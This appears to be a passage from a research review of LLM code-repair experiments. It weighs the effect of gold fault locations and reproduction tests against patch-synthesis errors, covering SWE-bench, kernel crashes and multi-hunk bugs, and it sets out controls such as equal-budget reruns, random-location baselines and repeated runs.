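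The reproduction tests supply requirements, but they also give the agent much of the information it needs to locate the bug. A test imports the relevant module and calls the relevant function, and its error output often points further into the code. The unaided agent read an average of 8.0 files per task, compared with 4.0 when given the gold locations and 4.4 when given the reproduction tests.

### Tests written without the answers

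Li and colleagues ran a second experiment without gold information. A stronger model read the issue, explored the project and wrote one of the five signals in 50 steps. For reproduction tests, its instructions were to write tests that fail before a correct fix, pass after it and cover all the corner cases. A weaker model then had 70 steps to repair the bug with that signal, so the total matched the 120 steps of an ordinary run. GPT-5 wrote the signals for GPT-4o on Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them for GPT-5 on the other sets.

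The table gives the gain in percentage points over the weaker model alone, on 100 randomly chosen tasks from each set:

| Signal written by the stronger model | Verified | Live | Pro (Python) | Pro (Go) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Edit locations | 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| API usage | 8 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Execution context | 14 | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Reproduction tests | 26 | 24 | 28 | 19 |

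Reproduction tests came first on all four sets, by 7 to 17 points. This lead is unlikely to be luck, because the difference between two averages of three runs on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points if the results vary as much as those of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents. The order of the middle three signals is much less certain, because most gaps between them are 6 points or less. Edit locations came fourth on three sets and third on Verified. If the weaker model was again instructed to edit only the listed locations, a single missing location could have prevented a correct repair, lowering the score for this signal in particular.

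So the objection doesn't account for the ranking. A test can be the most useful information to give an agent even when whoever wrote it has never seen the grading tests. Tests were also not much harder to produce than locations. On the three newer sets, the stronger model took about as many steps to write tests as to find the edit locations, and on Verified it took 18 steps to write tests and 32 to find the locations.

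The reply accounts less well for the size of the effect. The gains of 19 to 28 points are roughly half of the 42 to 46 points that the gold tests added, though the two sets of averages cover different tasks and probably different models. Some of the difference presumably comes from information that only the grading tests contain, and some comes from mistakes in the tests that the stronger model wrote.

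The second experiment also mixes the value of a test with the ability of the model that wrote it. To write a good test, a model has to decide what correct behaviour is, and the weaker model receives that decision through the test. A model that finds the edit locations may understand the bug just as well, but a list of files and lines conveys almost none of that understanding. When Li and colleagues used the weaker model for both steps on Live, it gained at most 4 points over its ordinary runs. Writing tests first therefore helps little unless the test writer understands the task better than the model that makes the repair.

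With the written tests, the pair of models also solved more tasks than the stronger model working alone, which suggests that the test adds something to the stronger model's ability. In every run, the pair solved more than four tasks that neither model had solved separately. This is weaker evidence, because another attempt might produce a few new successes per hundred tasks anyway.

Memorization is another problem, since a stronger model may remember the developers' tests or the release notes that describe the fix. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a Django task whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the Django 4.1 release notes. The risk is lower with Live and Pro, which are newer than Verified, but it remains because Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out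 after both.

### When the required behaviour is unclear

In the `edit_only` task, a model could open the right file, understand the problem and write good code, and still fail because it gave the parameter a different name. This is an extreme case of a failure in neither localization nor patch synthesis, but an oracle-localization experiment would count it as a failure to write the patch.

The paired results show how common such misclassification could be. GPT-5 failed on 71% of the Python tasks from Pro when it had the gold locations and the regression tests, and on 20% when it had the gold locations and the reproduction tests. Almost three-quarters of the failures that looked like an inability to write the patch therefore disappeared once the model could read and run the reproduction tests. GPT-4o's failures on Verified fell from 60% to 35%, a reduction of about two-fifths.

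These shares are upper limits on the effect of unclear requirements, because running a test also exposes ordinary coding mistakes. An agent that knows exactly what the code should do may still misplace a condition, see the test fail and correct the error, in which case the test has helped with patch synthesis. The results by task type also suggest that unguessable names are not the main reason the tests help. A new feature usually involves more naming than a bug fix, but reproduction tests added about as much for new features (46 points) as for bug fixes (44 points).

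Still, some issues clearly omitted requirements. Filtering removed only 41 tasks from Verified, so at least 41 of its 82 known defective tasks remained. GPT-4o with all five signals failed on at most about 14 tasks in total, so it must have repaired at least 27 of the defective ones, probably because the signals supplied the missing details.

The Go tasks may have a similar problem. Li and colleagues found that the reproduction tests for these tasks mostly fail to compile, probably because they use functions or parameters that don't exist yet. If so, the fix has to match those names exactly, which an agent can do only if the task description gives them or it guesses correctly.

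Other requirements are unclear only to a model that doesn't think the issue through. For example, a report may describe one failing input and leave the reader to realise that related inputs fail too. Such cases seem to be common, because the stronger models in the second experiment wrote tests that captured useful requirements, using the same issue and code that the weaker model had. A better bug report or a better model would help with these failures. For a test that requires `edit_only`, only changing the task would help, unless the model has memorized the answer.

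## Right file, wrong fix in kernel crashes and multi-place bugs

Most of the bugs discussed so far have short fixes that a test suite can check. Researchers have also tried repair systems on crashes in the Linux kernel, which has no comparable test suite, and on bugs that need changes in several places. In both cases, systems often edit the right file but still fail to fix the bug.

### Eighty kernel crashes

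The Linux kernel manages memory, hardware and running programs. A service called syzbot finds bugs in it by running generated programs until something crashes. A September 2026 survey of research on kernel bugs includes a repair experiment on 80 of these crashes. The researchers ran thirteen configurations, eleven without help and two with gold locations.

The simplest unaided configuration is a single prompt, and Best-of-N samples several answers. ChatRepair and ThinkRepair have the model work on a patch through conversation or guided reasoning. RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and two RGym agents choose their own steps. CrashFixer is designed for kernel crashes. The remaining two unaided configurations are recent coding agents based on Claude Fable 5 and Codex 5.6. The aided configurations come from *KGym* (2024), an earlier kernel benchmark, and supply either the gold files or the gold functions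 too.

| Configuration | Fixed (of 80) | Partly fixed (of 80) | Edited a gold file | Edited exactly the gold files | Edited exactly the gold functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrashFixer | 5 | 20 | 61% | 45% | 14% |
| Codex 5.6 agent | 4 | 17 | 64% | 46% | 16% |
| RGym, exploration agent | 4 | 16 | 56% | 44% | 14% |
| Best-of-N | 3 | 20 | 55% | 44% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5 agent | 3 | 19 | 62% | 45% | 15% |
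| Single prompt | 2 | 21 | 65% | 48% | 15% |
| RGym, simple agent | 2 | 14 | 60% | 42% | 14% |
| AutoCodeRover | 2 | 9 | 55% | 41% | 14% |
| RepairAgent | 1 | 4 | 59% | 41% | 15% |
| ThinkRepair | 0 | 23 | 66% | 45% | 15% |
| ChatRepair | 0 | 6 | 55% | 39% | 12% |
| Given gold files and functions | 2 | 4 | 95% | 80% | 64% |
| Given gold files | 0 | 10 | 100% | 95% | 21% |

The researchers summarise these results as a repair rate of at most 6%. That figure comes from CrashFixer, which had no gold locations and repaired 5 out of 80. The rate was 0% with gold files and 2.5% with gold functions.

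The gold locations led the model to edit the right code. Given the gold files, it changed exactly those files for 76 crashes and fixed none of them. Given the gold functions, it changed exactly those functions for about 51 crashes, and at least 49 of those patches were not complete fixes. The researchers conclude that the obstacle is writing a correct fix rather than finding where it goes.

However, the two aided rows are poor evidence of what a gold location adds, because neither has a matching unaided run. The single prompt fixed or partly fixed 23 crashes without help, compared with 10 and 6 for the aided configurations. Correct locations are unlikely to have reduced the number of fixes that much, so something else probably differed, such as the prompt or the answer format. In its original experiments, *KGym* asked models for Git patches, many of which did not apply.

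In those original experiments, GPT-4 Turbo solved 15 bugs (5.38%) when it had the gold files and about two (0.72%) when BM25 chose the files. The gold files helped a model that could not search for itself, but even with them it failed on nearly 95% of the bugs.

Finding the right functions was also hard. The unaided configurations usually edited a gold file, but only 12% to 16% of their patches changed exactly the gold functions. None of these configurations found the complete set of functions for any of the 31 crashes whose fix covers several. Exact match is a strict test, but even allowing for that, the evidence that localization is far easier than repair is much stronger for files than for functions.

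### Judging the cause of a crash

A syzbot report often includes a reproducer, a short program that triggers the crash. Rerunning it after a repair shows whether the crash is gone, but not whether the kernel still works properly. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of recent kernel crashes, describes three kinds of patch that stop a crash without fixing its cause. Some return early, so the faulty code never runs. Others replace a bad value with a valid one when they should report an error. A third group fixes the immediate fault but leaves other data or the error handling inconsistent.

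Such patches are common. *kAgent* (2025), which describes the agent that the survey calls CrashFixer, reports a review of 79 crash-stopping patches. Twenty-six were equivalent to the developers' fix, 12 addressed the right cause in a somewhat different way, and 41 were wrong. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025), which introduced the RGym agents, reports a similar check of 31 GPT-4o patches. Ten matched the meaning of the developers' fix and 14 had little in common with it. The other seven changed the correct functions and stopped the crash but did not properly address its cause, so a benchmark that only reran the reproducer would have counted them as repairs.

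In the experiment on 80 crashes, two language models separately compared each patch with the kernel developers' merged fix, judged whether it resolved the same root cause, and gave reasons. When the models disagreed, two of the researchers decided. In a check of 100 patches, the researchers agreed with the models' verdicts on 89% and with each other on 94%. They also built 36 of the patched kernels and reran the reproducers, and the results matched the models' verdicts in 32 cases.

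This method catches patches that only hide a crash but, like the manual check of kPAR's patches, may reject a valid repair. So few patches succeed that wrongly rejecting four of CrashFixer's would nearly halve its measured total, so the table can't reliably rank configurations that fixed between two and five crashes.

### Crashes that are easy to locate and hard to repair

The 80 crashes were chosen because developers had to revise their first fix. Among kernel bugs with a traceable patch history, only 21% needed more than one version of the patch. This selects for crashes whose fixes were hard to write, so the 80 are much harder than average. Some revisions may have been minor, but a model that reproduced a developer's first attempt could still fall short of the merged fix.

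The relevant files may be easier to find in this sample than in kernel bugs generally. The fix changes only one file in 62 of the 80 crashes (78%), compared with 57% of all fixed bugs in the survey's data. A sample like this will tend to make patch synthesis look like the main problem. A random sample of kernel bugs would probably include more failures to find every relevant file.

The systems also got no feedback from compiling each patched kernel and rerunning the crash, which would have been too expensive at this scale. Several of them depend on such feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that its absence may have lowered the scores. Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified but fixed only 3 of these crashes. The missing feedback, the choice of hard cases and the stricter grading could each account for part of that gap.

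### Four agents on multi-hunk bugs

A multi-hunk bug is one whose gold patch has at least two separate hunks, or blocks of consecutive changed lines. Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran four coding agents on such bugs in *Beyond Accuracy*. The revised version of the study covers 404 bugs, 372 from Java projects in Defects4J and 32 from SWE-bench Verified. The agents received a bug report and could compile the code and run tests. For the Java bugs, they had a script that ran the tests that exposed the bug.

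| Agent and model | Edited every gold file | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 267 (66.1%) | 375 (92.8%) |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 304 (75.2%) | 353 (87.4%) |
| Gemini-CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 199 (49.3%) | 174 (43.1%) |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-coder-flash | 163 (40.3%) | 109 (27.0%) |

Nashid and colleagues counted a bug as located if the agent's patch compiled and changed every gold file, even if it also changed others. By this measure, Claude Code repaired 108 more bugs than it located. It missed at least one gold file for 137 bugs, so it must have repaired at least 108 of those, or 79%. Codex repaired at least 49 of the 100 bugs it failed to locate.

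The main reason is probably that many bugs can be fixed in more than one place. In one bug from Codec, a Java library for encoding data, a comparison could fail when a value was missing. The developers deleted one file, added a safe comparison method to a second, and called it from a third. Claude Code changed only the third file, adding a check for the missing value, and its patch passed all the tests. The measure counts this as a localization failure because Claude Code didn't edit the other two gold files.

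Weak tests may explain some of the other cases. Nashid and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the agents' patches are equivalent to the developers' fixes.

The measure can also overstate how often agents locate the bug. For 266 of the 404 bugs, all the gold hunks are in one file, so an agent that edits the wrong function in that file still counts as having located the bug.

### Located bugs that no agent repaired

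Gemini-CLI located at least 25 bugs that it failed to repair, and Qwen Code at least 54. Nashid and colleagues call this the localization-repair gap. Their main evidence comes from the 12 bugs that none of the four agents repaired. For seven of them, at least one agent edited every gold file. For one bug in JacksonDatabind, a Java library for converting data, three agents did.

But the agents also had more trouble locating these 12 bugs. They edited every gold file in 15 of their 48 attempts (31%), compared with 58% of attempts across the whole benchmark. Claude Code did so for only two of the 12. Localization and patch synthesis both seem to have been difficult here, and the totals don't separate their effects.

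The paper also reports that the unrepaired bugs have 48% more hunks than average, 5.67 compared with 3.84. That difference comes from a single bug with 26 hunks. The other 11 average 3.82.

How much the hunks differ from one another may matter more. The researchers measure this with a score called hunk divergence:

divergence = ln(n) × average difference between pairs of hunks

Here n is the number of hunks, and the difference between two hunks ranges from 0 to 1, depending on their text and how far apart they are in the code. Five identical hunks score 0, and five that differ as much as possible score ln(5), or about 1.61. The 12 bugs that no agent repaired average 0.65, compared with 0.45 for the full set, and still average 0.56 without the 26-hunk bug. Seven of the 12 have all their hunks in one file.

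Because this evidence is observational, it can't show how many failures the gold locations would have prevented. Given a list of files, agents might have repaired the five bugs that none of them located, or they might have failed anyway. The seven located bugs show only that editing the right files was not enough in those attempts.

In the study's one intervention, the researchers gave Gemini-CLI better code-search tools, rather than gold locations, on 82 of the bugs. It located 48 bugs instead of 42 and repaired 47 instead of 39. With the tools, Qwen Code located one more bug and repaired two more. The researchers appear to have run each condition only once, so even Gemini-CLI's gain could be partly luck.

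### The same incomplete fix from three agents

One of the seven located bugs comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The code had to accept both text and raw bytes. In Python, the text `"END"` and the bytes `b"END"` are unequal, so a comparison that mixes the two types can give the wrong answer without raising an error.

The developers changed six places in two files, including comparisons deep inside the code, to handle both types consistently. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini-CLI all edited both files, but each only converted bytes to text at the start of a function and left the rest of the code unchanged. Nashid and colleagues report that the original test still failed and the patches broke other tests. They recommend that after changing a variable's type, an agent should check every place that uses the variable.

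Giving these agents the gold files would have told them nothing new. Giving them the gold lines might have helped, because those lines would have pointed to the comparisons the agents had not changed. The same failure therefore looks like a patch-synthesis error when researchers measure location by file, and partly like a localization error when they measure it by line.

A faulty test setup could also explain the failure. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of Verified's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, for example because a project needs incompatible versions of other software. It doesn't name the tasks, so the Astropy bug may not be among them. Running the developers' patch in the same environment would show whether the test could pass there.

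In a bug from Closure, a tool that processes JavaScript, missing a file directly caused new failures. The fix changes three files, but Claude Code and Codex each edited only two. Claude Code fixed all 12 failing tests and Codex fixed 10, but both broke two other tests. Their edits changed how the program represents certain data, but the code in the third file still relied on the old form. A list of gold files could plausibly have helped, as could investigating the two new test failures.

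### Exact locations without tools

*Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (Nashid, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on the same 372 Java bugs that did give models the precise location of the faulty code. The six models also received the code itself, the bug description, and the failing tests with their error messages. Each model wrote one patch per bug without using any tools. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, repaired 100 bugs (26.9%). It repaired 133 (35.8%) when it was also given examples of similar fixes and a chance to revise its patch after seeing errors.

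Both studies included Gemini 2.5 Flash. It repaired 50 of the Java bugs when it was given the exact location but no tools. It repaired 155 in Gemini-CLI, where it had to find the location itself but could compile the code and run the tests.

The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the earlier experiment turned off the model's extended reasoning and the agent could make many attempts. Still, when the model was given the exact location, 290 of its 322 failures were patches that didn't compile, while only 25 of Gemini-CLI's 404 patches failed to compile. Many of the failures that remained after perfect localization were therefore basic coding errors, which an agent can often find and fix by compiling its patch.

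## Whether the gain comes from the location or from another attempt

Language models can give different answers each time they run, so a repair system that retries the bugs it failed to fix will fix some of them without any new information. If experimenters supply gold locations for the second attempt, they can't tell these lucky repairs from the ones that the locations made possible.

Sepidband and colleagues reran 209 failures with gold locations, which led to between 33 and 76 repairs. Nobody measured how often a plain rerun of that pipeline would succeed, but if it had a 10% chance of fixing each bug, it would fix about 21. On that assumption, another attempt alone would explain between about a quarter and two-thirds of the repairs.

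### How often a plain rerun succeeds

Published repeat runs suggest that 10% is a reasonable guess. In *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced that agent, GPT-4 fixed 17.94% of SWE-bench Lite in an average run and 23.89% in at least one of two runs. A second attempt therefore fixed about 7% of the bugs that the first had missed:

(23.89 − 17.94) / (100 − 17.94) = 0.07

More attempts fix more bugs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 in a small agent five times on Verified. It fixed 63.5% of the bugs in an average run, and 76.2% were fixed in at least one of the five runs. By the same calculation, four reruns would fix 35% of the failures from a single run.

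Agentless's results may vary less from run to run, since it chooses among 40 patches each time. In Al Mamun and Uddin's three runs of the pipeline, the other two runs between them fixed 11% of the bugs that the best run had missed, and 17% of those that the worst had missed. A single rerun of Agentless would therefore probably fix somewhat less than 10% of the bugs that the first run missed.

In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of another attempt, using Verified. They returned the agent in each failed run to a point shortly before its first change to the source code and let it continue. In some conditions the agent received a repair plan from another model. In a control condition without any such help, Qwen3-Coder fixed 9 of 223 bugs (4.0%) and Devstral-Small fixed 14 of 174 (8.0%). A full rerun might have fixed more, because here the agent kept its earlier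 reading and reasoning, including any mistakes.

Without a control condition in which the model retried with no plan, some useless plans would have looked helpful. When Devstral-Small retried bugs it had failed to fix, it fixed 14 with no plan and 12 with plans from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. With plans from GPT-5.6 Sol it fixed 53, far more than luck can explain.

### Why both runs should cover every bug

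Suppose a system fixes a particular bug with probability p when it has no location and q when it has the gold location. If experimenters run every bug both ways, the expected wins minus the expected losses are:

(1 − p)q − p(1 − q) = q − p

A win is a bug fixed only when the system is given the location, and a loss is a bug fixed only when it isn't. If the system fixes a bug with probability q with the location and p without it, the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss is q − p, which is the effect of the location. If the location makes no difference, q equals p, and wins and losses cancel on average. For example, a bug that the system fixes half the time either way will be a win in a quarter of experiments and a loss in another quarter.

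An experiment that gives the agent the bug's location and reruns only failures measures (1 − p)q, where p is the success rate without the location and q is the rate with it. It misses runs that succeeded without the location but would have failed with it, so the result is positive even when the location is useless. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents that recover from errors. The average effect of an intervention is the share of runs it changes from failure to success minus the share it changes from success to failure, so a success after an intervention doesn't prove that the intervention helped.

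Giving an agent a plan can turn many successful runs into failures. When Patel and colleagues resumed 178 successful runs without a plan, 10 of them failed. The same number failed with GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, so those plans did no detectable harm. With plans from a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, 26 failed. The weaker model's plans also rescued at least 15 failed runs, but the total number of repairs fell from 228 to 217, a drop that an experiment limited to failed runs would have missed.

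Rerunning only an agent's failures with gold locations could be misleading. In the hardware experiment by Zou and colleagues, this would have shown Claude Code's 120 gains but not its 113 losses.

Experimenters who can rerun only the failures can still remove the bias by running each one twice more, once with the gold location and once without. The expected difference is (1 − p)(q − p), which is zero when the location has no effect. This design measures the benefit for bugs that the system tends to fail on, but it can't show whether the location would spoil repairs that already worked.

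### Fresh programs compared with edits to suspicious lines

In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) tested whether a model does better by editing the suspicious part of a failed program or by starting again. Three models, with 26 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote one program for every problem in three sets of short Python tasks, and 488 of the programs failed. Jha used the Ochiai formula to find the lines most closely associated with the failing tests. If several lines tied for the highest score, Jha treated everything from the first to the last of them as suspicious.

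This gave a usable location for 177 programs. For most of the others, the suspicious stretch covered more than 60% of the function, which is too much to call a location. Each of the 177 programs then went through three conditions, with 16 attempts in each:

- **Fresh solution:** the model saw only the original problem and wrote a new program.
- **Suspicious lines:** Jha removed the suspicious lines, and the model filled the gap after reading the code before and after it.
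- **Random lines:** the model did the same for an equally long stretch elsewhere in the program.

| Condition | Programs repaired at least once | Successful attempts | Attempts that left the program unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh solution | 49 of 176 | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Suspicious lines | 12 of 177 | 4.3% | 48.9% |
| Random lines | 2 of 177 | 1.1% | 41.4% |

Fresh solutions repaired 40 programs that editing the suspicious lines did not, while the edits repaired 3 that fresh solutions did not (p = 3 × 10⁻⁹). Fresh solutions led 19 to 1 for each of the two Qwen models. They led 2 to 1 for the third model, Gemma, but that is too few cases to show anything. Jha later repeated the test with a Mistral model, and fresh solutions led 25 to 0.

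The comparison with random lines is the better test of whether location matters, because the two conditions differ only in where the model had to edit. Editing the suspicious lines repaired 11 programs that editing random lines did not, and the reverse happened once. With the three models combined, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 after correction for multiple tests).

The result is not statistically significant in any single model, though. The splits were 4 to 0, 4 to 1 and 3 to 0, and even a split of 5 to 0 has a p-value of 0.06, so no model had enough cases to pass this test. Jha's main analysis makes better use of the data by comparing success rates over all 16 attempts, but it found no significant difference in any model either. Jha calls the benefit of the location suggestive. The difference is in the same direction in all three models, so the location probably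 helped, but the experiment is too small to say by how much.

### Why the targeted edits did so badly

In 48.9% of attempts, the model filled the gap with exactly the code that Jha had removed, which is understandable because the model had written the surrounding code to go with those lines. These repeats explain only part of why editing suspicious lines succeeded less often than writing a fresh solution. Among attempts that changed the program, 8.5% of the edits succeeded, compared with 11.3% of the fresh solutions.

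Jha also tried removing two more lines on each side, which raised the typical gap from one line to five. The model then reproduced the old code less than 5% of the time, but the edits still did worse than fresh solutions.

Seeing its own failed program can make a model less likely to succeed, even when it is free to rewrite the whole program. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters succeeded 6 to 7 percentage points less often when they saw their failed program than when they tried again without seeing it. Real test feedback made no detectable difference compared with a placebo. With 7 billion parameters, trying again without seeing the failed program was no longer clearly better.

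Comparing by tokens may be fairer to the edits than counting attempts, because the edits are so short. An edit averaged 21.7 tokens and a fresh solution 371.1, so 16 edits used slightly fewer tokens than one fresh solution. The 16 edits together repaired 6.8% of the programs, while a single fresh solution succeeded 10.1% of the time. The edits are therefore the better choice only when the token budget is too small for one fresh solution.

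These results don't mean that knowing a bug's location is useless, because the locations were predictions from the Ochiai formula and some may have been wrong. The model could also rewrite only one short stretch of a failed program, whereas an agent given a gold location can edit anywhere. The model's poor results reflect that restriction as well as the location.

The tasks are also very different from repairs in a large project. Rewriting a single function takes a few hundred tokens, but rewriting a project like Django to fix one bug would be impractical. For a large project, the equivalent of a fresh solution is another complete run of the repair system.

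Even for short functions, the locations depended on extra tests that an ordinary repair tool wouldn't have. With only the tests that come with each problem, Jha could locate the fault in 44 of the 488 programs (9.0%), and neither comparison was significant after correction. Jha worked alone and reports fixing five bugs in the experiment's software, each of which had changed a result, so independent replication would be valuable.

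### A targeted intervention that beat rerunning

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that intervening at a suspicious step worked better than rerunning, though it studied web tasks rather than code repair. The study used 536 failed runs by teams of agents. Its method checks each step for signs of trouble, such as an agent repeating itself or ignoring a requirement. When it finds a suspicious step, it restores the run to that point, gives an instruction suited to the type of problem, and lets the agents continue.

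| Method | Runs repaired |
|---|---|
| Instruction at a suspicious step | 108 (20.15%) |
| Up to three full reruns with no guidance | 37 (6.90%) |
| Restart at a random step | 20 (3.73%) |
| Restart at the last step | 7 (1.31%) |

The targeted method repaired almost three times as many runs as full reruns did, even though each failed run could be rerun up to three times. Luck still affected the results a lot. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. On average, about 28 of the 54 failed in each round, which is not far from the 37 failed runs that up to three reruns repaired.

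The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right step. Unlike the targeted method, the random restarts both chose the step at random and gave the agent no information about what had gone wrong. Giving the same kind of instruction at a random step would have separated the effect of the step from the effect of the instruction.

Patel and colleagues' results suggest that the advice can matter more than where the agent restarts. Qwen3-Coder had failed to fix 223 bugs. Given the same plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, it fixed 79 of them when it resumed its earlier run and 81 when it started from the beginning.

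The disagreement with Jha has at least two likely causes. Luan and colleagues let the agents redo everything after the suspicious step, while Jha's models could only fill a small gap. Plain retries also worked much less well on the web tasks, where up to three of them repaired 6.9% of failures, than on the short programs, where 16 of them repaired 27.8%. A gold-location experiment with an agent is closer to Luan and colleagues' setting in that the agent can change its whole approach. How well retries work depends on the agent and the bugs, so researchers have to measure it each time.

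### An equal-budget rerun

The first control for a gold-location experiment is a run without the location, on the same bugs and under the same limits on attempts, time and tokens. If the system with gold locations can write ten patches, and a bug counts as fixed when any of them works, the system without them needs ten patches too.

Jha reviewed localization studies and found none that used an equal-budget retry or a random location as a control. This is slightly harsh. Al Awad and Ivanov's unaided runs covered the same bugs under the same 30-minute limit. Tamoyan and colleagues' hints from randomly chosen bugs come close to a random location, although they changed the diagnosis as well as the location.

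### A random location of the same size

An equal-budget rerun can show that a hint helps without showing that the location in it matters. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, found a clear example in programs that control a simulated robot arm. They gave a model up to five more attempts at 252 failed programs:

| Feedback before each retry | Failures repaired |
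|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Advice chosen for the failure | 85.3% |
| Advice chosen for a different failure | 86.1% |

The retries without feedback show that about 17 points of the 85.3% came from the advice. The mismatched advice did just as well, so there is no sign that matching the advice to the failure helped, although the margin of error allows for a benefit of up to 5 points. Any instructions suited to the general task may have been enough.

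A gold-location prompt could work in the same way. Some agents often finish without changing any existing source file, and a prompt that names any place to edit might get them to start editing. To test this, the control should give a random location with the same wording and the same number of files, functions or lines. The location should also contain working code, because in an early version of Jha's experiment the random lines sometimes fell entirely within comments, where no edit could repair anything. Decoy text like that used by Zhao and colleagues is a related control, but it tests the effect of added context, not the choice of where to edit.

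An experiment that tests random locations still needs a run with no location, because a wrong hint can do harm. Suppose gold locations raise the resolved rate by 3 points over no location and random ones lower it by 5. Gold locations then score 8 points above random ones, but a developer who supplied the right location would gain only 3. Comparing gold locations with random ones shows whether it matters which place the prompt names, but measuring the practical benefit requires the run with no location.

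### Repeated runs

Running every bug both ways removes the bias from luck, but it doesn't remove the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed in each condition:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the resolved rate between identical runs, and Δ is the size of the gain, both in percentage points. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. At the median σ of 1.5 points, an experiment needs 2 runs per condition to detect a gain of 5 points, 9 for 2 points and 36 for 1 point.

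By this formula, detecting GPT-5.6 Luna's 2.8-point gain from gold functions would take about 5 runs, and detecting its 0.8-point gain from gold files would take 56. Somewhat fewer runs would be enough if Luna's results vary less than those of the agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

Repeated runs reduce the noise from the model's changing answers, but only a larger set of bugs can reduce the noise from the choice of bugs. Wang (2025) measures the two separately in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. When Wang compared two closely related models on SWE-bench Verified, the noise from changing answers was about six times as large as the noise from the choice of bugs. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of each model from training) raised the measured difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Comparing one model with and without gold locations is similar, so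 repeating the runs is likely to be worthwhile.
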